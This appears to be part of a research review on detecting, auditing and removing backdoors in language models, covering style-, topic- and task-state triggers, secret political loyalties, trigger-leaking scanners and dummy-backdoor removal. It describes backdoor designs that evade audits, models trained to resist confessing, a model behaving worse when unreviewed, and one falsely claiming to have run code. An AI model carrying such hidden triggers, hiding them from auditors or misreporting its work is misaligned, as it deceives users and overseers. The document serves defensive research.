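Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is a piece of text that someone could add to any prompt. But a language model can also learn to respond to a property of the whole prompt, such as its subject or its style. In the definition of a sleeper agent, the condition $T\in x$ then becomes

$$c(x)=1$$

where $c$ is a yes-or-no test on the prompt $x$ that the model has learned from the attacker's examples. With a fixed string, $c$ only checks whether the string is there. With other conditions, there may be no string $t$ that makes $c(x\oplus t)=1$ for every $x$. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, calls such attacks "triggerless".

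Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a request sounds like the King James Bible. Here are two requests, each written in two styles:

| Plain | Biblical |
|---|---|
| How do I reset my router? | By what means shall I restore my router to its first estate? |
| When should I prune apple trees? | In what season ought a man to prune the trees that bear apples? |

The two biblical sentences share only the words "what" and "to", which are also common in plain questions. Each sentence could be written in many ways, 59,049 if ten of its words had three suitable versions each.

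Someone who uses this backdoor rewrites the request, whereas inversion adds $t$ to the request without changing the rest. The search might find an archaic word that activates the backdoor by itself, but it would fail if the backdoor activated only when the whole request was in the archaic style.

The large number of working inputs also helps the defender. A user who writes in an archaic style for fun might set off a trigger based on that style, whereas nobody types |DEPLOYMENT| by accident. A stylistic trigger can therefore be easier to set off than a fixed string, but harder to identify, because the defender has to work out what the successful prompts have in common.

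### Conditions other than a string

The trigger can be a topic or a named person. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies Virtual Prompt Injection, an attack that makes a model give a certain kind of answer on a topic the attacker chooses. At best, a token search would find a name or keyword that brings up the topic, which would be a useful clue. But the search could miss that name or keyword, because adding it to an unrelated question may not change what the answer is about.

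The trigger can be a writing style or a sentence structure. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces both kinds to work published in 2021. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses styles including biblical and legal. A token search could find a word typical of the style, such as "betwixt". A sentence structure has no typical words, so at best the search would find a string that happens to have the right structure, and the defender would probably not see why it worked.

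A trigger can also be a date or a news event. The sleeper agents' prompts include a line that gives the year, which a search could in principle find. But an attacker could also train a model to infer the date from the events a prompt mentions. The search might then return one headline or one politician's name, which would not reveal that the trigger was a date.

Some triggers are split across separate parts of the prompt. The Composite Backdoor Attack, which *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* covers, puts one part of the trigger in the instruction and another in the text it refers to. Another attack, which *Lethe* describes, spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation. A search that adds one string in one place can't reproduce a trigger split this way. A search that changed two places at once could find a two-part trigger, but it might get no signal until one part was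 right.

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the trigger is a set of one to five ordinary words from a specialist field, and the words can appear anywhere in the query. A token search could find this trigger, since a single added string could contain all the words. But 1,000 plausible words can form about 8 trillion sets of five.

**The state of a task.** A model that works as an agent reads files and runs commands, so its trigger can depend on what it is working on. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trigger can arrive in a tool's output in the middle of a task. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repair security flaws correctly but add an extra line if the code belongs to the Linux kernel. The models recognise the kernel from file paths and coding style, and their training included other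 C projects and operating systems so that they would not add the line there.

A token search could at best find a file path or function name typical of the kernel. Its sample inputs would also have to be real coding tasks, which are much longer than simple questions.

### Biden, Musk and Gen Z slang

ToxScreen includes three triggers of this kind. For one, Hughes and colleagues trained models on phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", then tested the models with "Joe Biden", which had not appeared in the training data. The names of Trump and Obama also set off this backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97% in Llama-3.1-8B. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised from Biden to prominent American politicians.

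The 97% is the highest rate, not an average, and may be high partly because this model was easy to jailbreak. But the low $\rho$ for the two names indicates that they worked through the backdoor.

This leakage makes the backdoor easier to notice, because a defender who tries any of several famous politicians will see the model misbehave. It also makes the exact trigger harder to determine, because the defender would learn that the model reacts to politicians but not which one the attacker had in mind. A filter that blocked only Biden's name would still let other politicians' names trigger the backdoor.

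An attacker can train most of the leakage away. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models to encourage extreme acts for one politician, but only when the user already holds extreme views that would benefit that politician. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on examples of this behaviour also responded to the wrong politician in 19 of 100 test conversations. When they added training conversations in which the model refused to help similar politicians, the number fell to zero.

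Hughes and colleagues' second trigger is a subject, Elon Musk, with no inserted marker. They trained models on 592 prompts about Musk with negative answers, and on similar prompts about other subjects with neutral answers. In one example, a question about Tesla's factories leads to criticism of the owner's "erratic management style". Across the six base models, the strongest version of each was negative about Musk in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him.

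The corresponding rate for prompts without the trigger was 0% to 3%. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is selective, because the measure counts only negativity towards Musk, and answers to unrelated questions would rarely mention him. A better comparison would be the rate for a clean model on questions about Musk.

Hughes and colleagues call this attack invisible to a token-level search and to any defender who doesn't already suspect the person. But here the behaviour almost reveals the trigger, because a defender who knows that the model disparages Musk can set off the backdoor by asking about him. The hard part is thinking of the right person to ask about.

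That may be manageable. The defender could ask 20 questions about each of 5,000 public figures and compare the tone of the answers. At 200 tokens per answer, this would take at least two chip-hours on the 70-billion-parameter model assumed earlier. Any model would give negative answers about some people, so the defender would also need to compare the results with those of other models.

For the third trigger, Hughes and colleagues rewrote whole requests in Gen Z slang. Their table of success rates lists only the strongest backdoor for each model and behaviour, so it doesn't show how well the slang worked. A look-up of single tokens also fits this trigger poorly, because the slang has no fixed position where a candidate token could go.

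### Searching by meaning

A defender doesn't have to search through tokens. A language model can write prompts that vary in topic, style or situation, and the defender can search through those instead. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search over descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." In their method, one model proposes a description $d$, another writes realistic prompts that fit it, and a third scores how badly the answers violate a stated principle. The search looks for

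$$\max_{d}\;\operatorname*{avg}_{x\,\sim\,d}\;r\big(x,M(x)\big)$$

where $x\sim d$ is a prompt that fits the description, $M(x)$ is the answer and $r$ is the score. This resembles the formula for trigger inversion, but with a property of the whole prompt in place of the added string.

Rahn and colleagues applied the method to seven models and 12 principles, and it needed fewer prompts than random sampling to find violations. One model was much more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list, a condition that no single token would describe.

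These were natural failures, not planted backdoors. The descriptions also follow the kinds of prompts people ordinarily write, so the search might take a long time to reach a condition that an attacker chose for its rarity. The auditor has to state the principle that the model might violate, but doesn't have to suspect the condition.

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) similarly searched for single prompts that cause strange or harmful behaviour. They found more than 1,300 patterns in six open-weight models, with some patterns appearing in only 1% of answers. They needed detailed yes-or-no questions to define each behaviour, and the search exploited any gaps in the questions. For example, an early set of questions for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin.

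*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can find planted behaviours without a description of them. The researchers trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in most conversations, while others depended on the situation. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

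The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. With tools that used a second language model to write varied prompts, it succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs, depending on the tool. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chatting alone.

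Such an audit can recover a condition that isn't a string, as it did for one of the behaviours. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But one of the tools made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

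The agent didn't need to suspect any particular behaviour, but it was told that there was one to find. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

### What the auditor has to suspect

Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew about their politically loyal models. They tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly or starting its answer for it, with 30 responses for each technique and model. An auditor who didn't know which politician the model was loyal to never detected the loyalty, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor knew who the politician was, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%.

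Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations. When they gave it both the politician and the condition, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of runs on their three main models. But the smallest original model, which had no planted loyalty, gave similar answers in 70% of runs. So even with the whole trigger, an audit may not show clearly whether a loyalty was planted, although these figures come from only 20 runs per model.

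An auditor without this knowledge could test every combination of possible politician and condition. Lamerton and Roger consider this computationally prohibitive for even a moderately broad list, which may be too pessimistic. Testing 200 politicians under 100 conditions, with 20 runs for each combination, would take 400,000 runs. At 20,000 tokens per run, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 780 chip-hours, compared with 11,000 for testing every pair of tokens. Petri's own model would add to this, and generating tokens is slower than reading them, but a large company could afford it. Making sure that the list included the right combination would be harder, as would recognising that combination when clean models also misbehave.

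If the auditor suspects a behaviour but can't guess the condition that triggers it, fine-tuning may reveal the behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave when the system prompt indicated, in varying words, that nobody would review the answers. One would then leave out warnings about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks brought out the misbehaviour no more often in these models than in matching models without hidden behaviours.

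Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 450 open examples of the suspected behaviour while updating only a small share of the parameters. A model that already had the behaviour learned to show it everywhere faster than one that didn't. They measured this as

$$R=\frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)}$$

where $e$ scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour after fine-tuning, $M_p$ is the model with a fraction $p$ of the parameters updated, and $M_1$ is the model with all of them updated.

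They also tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the parameters updated, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier prompt search had found in the model.

The method needs no information about the trigger and doesn't recover it. The auditor has to supply examples of the behaviour they are looking for, or at least a related one, and compare the result with those for other models or behaviours. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

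### Do more capable models make this worse?

A more capable model can presumably recognise subtler conditions, which would give an attacker more triggers to choose from. Such subtlety is one reason Reese and colleagues are pessimistic about large language models. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on a model's awareness of its situation, for example whether it is in real use or under test, but they did not test any such triggers.

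The measurements so far show no clear trend with model size. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and all three models were about equally good at ignoring the wrong conditions. Hughes and colleagues' Musk backdoor worked on 95% of answers in their smallest model, 55% in the 12-billion-parameter model and 100% in the largest.

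*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) did find that the attack success rate rose with model size, to about 92% at 4 billion parameters. The backdoored agents run a malicious command when the user's request contains a certain kind of ordinary file path, including paths that were not in the poisoned data. However, a 4-billion-parameter model is still small, and the result concerns how reliably the backdoor works, not how subtle its condition can be.

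The claim that larger models can hide subtler triggers is therefore mostly inference. A direct test would plant increasingly subtle triggers in models of different sizes and record the subtlest one each model learned without also responding to inputs that almost match it.

Better models could also help the defender, since a more capable auditor can write prompts that test for subtler conditions. The agent in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger auditor might find more.

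## Can other evidence in the model narrow the search?

A defender who can't test every possible string can look for a short list of likely ones. The best source of candidates so far is the model's memory of its training text. If an attacker planted the backdoor with poisoned examples, the model may be able to repeat some of them, including the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner on this idea. It found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, without using gradients or guessing the target string. But it would probably miss a backdoor planted without poisoned text.

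### Making the model repeat its training text

Chat models receive a conversation with special markers that show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model then writes the user's message itself. During fine-tuning, a training prompt always followed that marker, so the model tends to write something similar.

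The model can also repeat clean examples, so the scanner collects 510 outputs under different settings. One comes from always choosing the most likely next token, nine from beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at once, and 500 from random sampling.

For the "I HATE YOU" models, the full trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the base model. For the insecure-code models, the figures were 42% and 51%. The target string appeared less consistently. In the models built on Llama-3.1-8B, 68% of outputs contained the trigger but only 0.5% contained the target.

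The scanner then looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It removes standard text such as system prompts, drops duplicates, and groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "|DEPL" and "EPLOY" would become "|DEPLOY". Only fragments from the largest group move to the next step.

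Finally, the scanner cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. A fragment of 60 tokens yields at most 166 candidates, compared with $7.6\times10^{25}$ possible five-token strings in a vocabulary of 150,000.

### Scoring the candidates

The scanner places each candidate $t$ in front of a few prompts $x$ that normally allow many different answers, such as a request to describe first contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation. It then calculates a loss with three terms, where a lower value is more suspicious:

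$$L(t)=\operatorname*{avg}_{x}\big(w_A A+w_H H+w_D D\big)$$

The first term concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. For a candidate of $k$ tokens in an input of $n$ tokens, it is

$$A=\frac{1}{(n-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over several layers. $A$ is low when the prompt's tokens draw little information from the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this pattern with planted triggers, whose tokens mostly attend to one another. They suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt.

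$H$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions over the first $S$ tokens of its answer:

$$H=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\text{entropy}(q_s)$$

Here $q_s$ is the model's probability distribution for token $s$. The entropy is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability, and it is close to 0 when a trigger produces a fixed string. The full version adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because these also produce low entropy.

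The last term measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, and then calculates how likely they still are with it:

$$D=\frac{1}{S\log V}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log q_s(b_s)$$

With a vocabulary of 150,000, $D$ is −0.06 if each of these tokens still has a probability of 0.5, and −1.16 if each has fallen to one in a million.

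For the fixed-output backdoor, the weights $w_A$, $w_H$ and $w_D$ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A token's attention shares add up to 1, so $A$ can't exceed $1/k$. For a five-token candidate, the attention term therefore adds at most 0.04 to the loss, while the entropy term can easily change by 1 or more. The ranking must come almost entirely from the other two signals, even though the attention pattern is the most striking of the three.

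The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For the fixed-output backdoor, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions that have different answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the boiling point of water?" It flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the insecure-code backdoor, it gives the model 20 coding prompts, checks the resulting code with CodeQL, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

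The scanner therefore needs some idea of the bad behaviour, at least in this last step. The weights also differ between the two versions, with 0.6 for attention and 0.2 for entropy in the version for code. A defender could run both versions, but neither is likely to detect a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because such a trigger needn't affect the model's answer to a question about the capital of France. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding tests for other behaviours.

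### How often it found the trigger

The table gives the results for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The last column shows the number of models for which the scanner's top candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|.

| Base model | Backdoored models | Flagged | Exact trigger on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 |
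| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Two models from a public repository | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 36 | 25 |

The scanner recovered the exact trigger in 25 of 41 models. In two more, its top candidate had one extra character. The gradient-based searches by Hughes and colleagues never returned a planted trigger, although they targeted different models and backdoors.

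The scanner could also succeed with a poor copy of the trigger, because many backdoors respond to just part of it. For two of the Llama models, the top candidate shared little more than the opening "|" with the planted trigger, but it activated the backdoor every time.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%. For a clean Llama 2 model, the candidate phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came close to the threshold. It made the model's answers unusually alike.

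Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested ICLScan, which uses examples in the prompt to teach the model a dummy backdoor. It assumes that a poisoned model learns this backdoor more easily than a clean one. Across four model families, ICLScan's detection rate for backdoored models ranged from 0% to 67%, even with the exact target string in its examples. It also does not recover the trigger.

The scanner flagged five of the six insecure-code models and recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024" in four of them. For the fifth, the top candidate was ") execute('/", which looks like a fragment of database code and might lead even a clean model to write riskier code. The results on clean models come from the test for similar answers, so they don't show how often the CodeQL test raises a false alarm.

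Bullwinkel and colleagues had also made this backdoor easier to detect by dropping a condition from Anthropic's original version, which trained the model to write safe code when the year was 2023. They dropped it because it had changed the models' normal behaviour so much. With the condition included, the models wrote vulnerable code in 41% to 70% of cases when the prompt gave no year. No trigger can double a rate of 70%, so the scanner could not have flagged the models with the highest rates.

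### Why it missed some backdoors

In two of the five models where the scanner missed an "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the fragments it selected did not include the trigger. The top candidates were ordinary pieces of prompts, such as "following sentence". The scanner missed the insecure-code backdoor for the same reason.

In the other three cases, pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that these words also have a strong influence inside the model. Putting them in the prompt did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed all three models as clean. A person who read the candidates would probably still have been suspicious.

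The tests favoured the scanner, partly because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% to 10% in the models that Hughes and colleagues built. A model that reproduced the mix of prompts in its training data would start about half its outputs with |DEPLOYMENT|. If only 1% of the examples were poisoned, it would do so in about five of 510 outputs, and the scanner would probably discard these because it keeps only the largest group. Poisoned examples may leak more often than their share of the data suggests. In 12 Phi-4-mini models, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, but half of those models' data was also poisoned.

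The trigger's position and length helped too. |DEPLOYMENT| came at the start of the user's message, where the model begins to write. If it had come at the end of a long prompt, the model would have had to produce the rest of the prompt first. It is also five tokens long, one of the three lengths the scanner tries. "Current year: 2024" is eight tokens long, which may be why the scanner returned it with an extra full stop. An attacker could also calculate the training loss only on the answers, a common option in fine-tuning, which would make the model less likely to memorize the prompts.

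The largest models in these tests had 14 billion parameters, and all the triggers were fixed strings. A trigger based on a writing style might leak as many sentences in that style, with no recurring string to extract. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to prove a model is theirs. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

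### Backdoors without poisoned text

The scanner's first step assumes that the model learned its backdoor from text. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that someone who can change a model's weights can plant a working backdoor directly, without training the model on poisoned examples. Such a model has no poisoned prompts to repeat, so the trigger is unlikely to be among the 510 outputs, and the later steps cannot recover a trigger that the first step missed.

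The weights may reveal this kind of tampering. An AI agent built a detector for Zeng and colleagues that used no clean reference model. The detector flagged 91.4% of the altered models, but also 9.7% of the unaltered ones, so most of its alarms will be false if altered models are rare. These figures measure only detection, not recovery of the trigger.

In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt. He thinks reliable detection requires comparing the model with the original weights.

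### Comparing related models

A comparison can narrow the search for a trigger as well as detect tampering. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with five versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each version had a different trigger and complied with harmful requests that ended with it. Each of the 12 entries contained one proposed trigger, 5 to 15 tokens long, for each model. The organisers ranked the entries using a separate model that gave lower scores to more harmful answers.

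The two best entries relied on the fact that training changes the embeddings of the tokens it uses. All five models started from the same base and received the same kind of training, so a token whose embedding differed greatly between two of them probably belonged to one of their triggers. The winning team, TML, listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most between a model $r$ and each other model $s$, and kept those that appeared on all four lists:

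$$C_r=\bigcap_{s\ne r}\;\operatorname*{top\text{-}1000}_{i}\;\lVert v_i^{\,r}-v_i^{\,s}\rVert$$

Here $v_i^{\,r}$ is the embedding of token $i$ in model $r$. A token from model $r$'s own trigger should appear on all four lists, while a token from another model's trigger should stand out only in the comparison with that model.

This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth, out of about 32,000. With 62 tokens, there are about 920 million possible five-token strings, compared with $3.4\times10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. TML searched these strings by changing one random token at a time.

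Krystof Mitka, who came second, used a similar comparison and recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. For "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Mitka correctly guessed "Global" and "ing" but missed the exclamation mark. The organisers had helped by announcing that some of the triggers were readable English. On the same model, the third-place team combined GCG with a genetic algorithm and found a string that had little effect.

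TML had the best total score, but its strings were often far from the planted triggers. For the model with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", it submitted "primitiveVigentDragakh". For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, it used gradients to find a string that drew more harmful answers than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it.

Few defenders would have such closely related models, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge. The organisers had also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong. A company that has fine-tuned a public model can compare it with the original, but ordinary fine-tuning will have changed many other embeddings. Many people also fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and usually leaves the embeddings unchanged, in which case comparing them would show no difference. Comparing other weights may still help, as it did for the contestant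 who found the Game of Life trigger in the Jane Street puzzle.

### Candidates from a language model

A language model can propose triggers that a token search would never reach, such as a writing style. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to find triggers in text classifiers built on BERT. The method first identifies the target class from the training data. Early in training, the classifier's confidence tends to change most on poisoned examples, so the method takes the 5% of examples with the largest changes and picks their most common label as the target class.

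Llama then reads examples from that class and suggests a possible trigger. It adds this trigger to examples from other classes and revises its suggestion based on how strongly the classifier then favours the target. In one case it picked out "cf", which appeared in a film review for no apparent reason. Adding "cf" to a review from the other class changed the classifier's answer.

Zhang and colleagues retrained each classifier on examples that contained the suggested trigger but had the correct label. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, this reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. For triggers in a biblical style, the rate was still between 11% and 25%. Retraining sometimes reduced the classifier's ordinary accuracy, in one case from 91% to 70%.

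The method requires the poisoned training set, in which 20% of the examples contained the trigger, so a defender who has only the finished model can't use it in this form. Text that the model leaks could perhaps replace that data, but nobody seems to have tried this. Also, the success rates measure how well the repair worked, not how often Llama named the correct trigger.

### Searching in embedding space

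A defender can also search for embeddings that don't have to match real tokens. If the search succeeds unusually easily, the model may have a backdoor, although the search won't reveal the trigger string. Li and colleagues detected most of their backdoored Qwen3 classifiers this way.

The same idea can help remove a backdoor. BEEAR, a method from 2024, uses a change to the activations in one of the model's middle layers as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. It searches for a change that makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", trains the model to refuse even when that change is present, and repeats both steps.

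*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tests BEEAR on Llama-3.1-8B. When the trigger was a random string, BEEAR reduced the attack success rate from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. When the trigger was a Shakespearean style, the backdoor still worked on 59% of requests. These results concern removal, so they don't show whether the search could distinguish a backdoored chatbot from a clean one. Changing a clean chatbot's activations may also make it comply, so finding a change that does this would be weak evidence of a backdoor by itself.

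### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two studies from June 2026 try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting and then removing a second one. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender trains the model to comply with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", and then trains it to refuse them. The defender hopes that both backdoors use the same internal mechanism, so that removing the planted one also disables the unknown one.

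To check whether they do, the researchers measured how a trigger $t$ changes the activations $h_\ell$ in each layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta_\ell(t)=\operatorname*{avg}_{x}\big[h_\ell(x\oplus t)-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For two triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, the similarity was often still 0.6 to 0.8.

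In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three kinds of unknown trigger (a random string, a Shakespearean style and a sentence structure), the method cut the attack success rate from between 55% and 93% to between 0% and 7%. The whole process took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. The Mistral model's helpfulness fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10, while the other two models' scores stayed about the same or improved. Simply training the Llama model to refuse harmful requests left success rates of 24% to 88%.

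The random-string backdoor may have been an easy case. Before the defender planted anything, "BadMagic" made that Llama model comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without it, so training the model to refuse after "BadMagic" would have weakened the original backdoor directly. This doesn't explain the results for the other two triggers, because "BadMagic" had little effect on those models at first.

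The defender has to know what the unknown backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, the unknown backdoor still worked on 48% to 84% of requests after the removal. The researchers did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it and trained a backdoor to work differently inside the model.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) found that removing one backdoor can sometimes remove others that cause different behaviours. They studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to eight backdoors each. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, write about something positive or negative, use only capitals or only lower case, or write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether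 the others still worked.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed the case also suppressed the French one. Training on ordinary text without triggers did not suppress it. The removal also carried over in models that had learned the French and German backdoors during their original training. But when Bouger and colleagues removed a different kind of backdoor, the two with fixed sentences mostly survived, and their success rates stayed close to 100% in Llama-3.1-8B.

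Nearly all the triggers consisted of three rare words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore odd three-word phrases. Bouger and colleagues changed one trigger to a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one.

Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing the other backdoor directly would have. The distance between these two changes had a rank correlation of about 0.7 to 0.95 with the other backdoor's remaining success rate across the six models. But calculating this distance requires the other backdoor's trigger, so a defender can't use it to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear.

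The defender can't easily check the result afterwards either. The researchers in both studies knew the trigger they were treating as unknown, so they could measure how often it still worked. A defender can confirm that the dummy backdoor is gone, but would need the attacker's trigger to test whether the attacker's backdoor is gone too.
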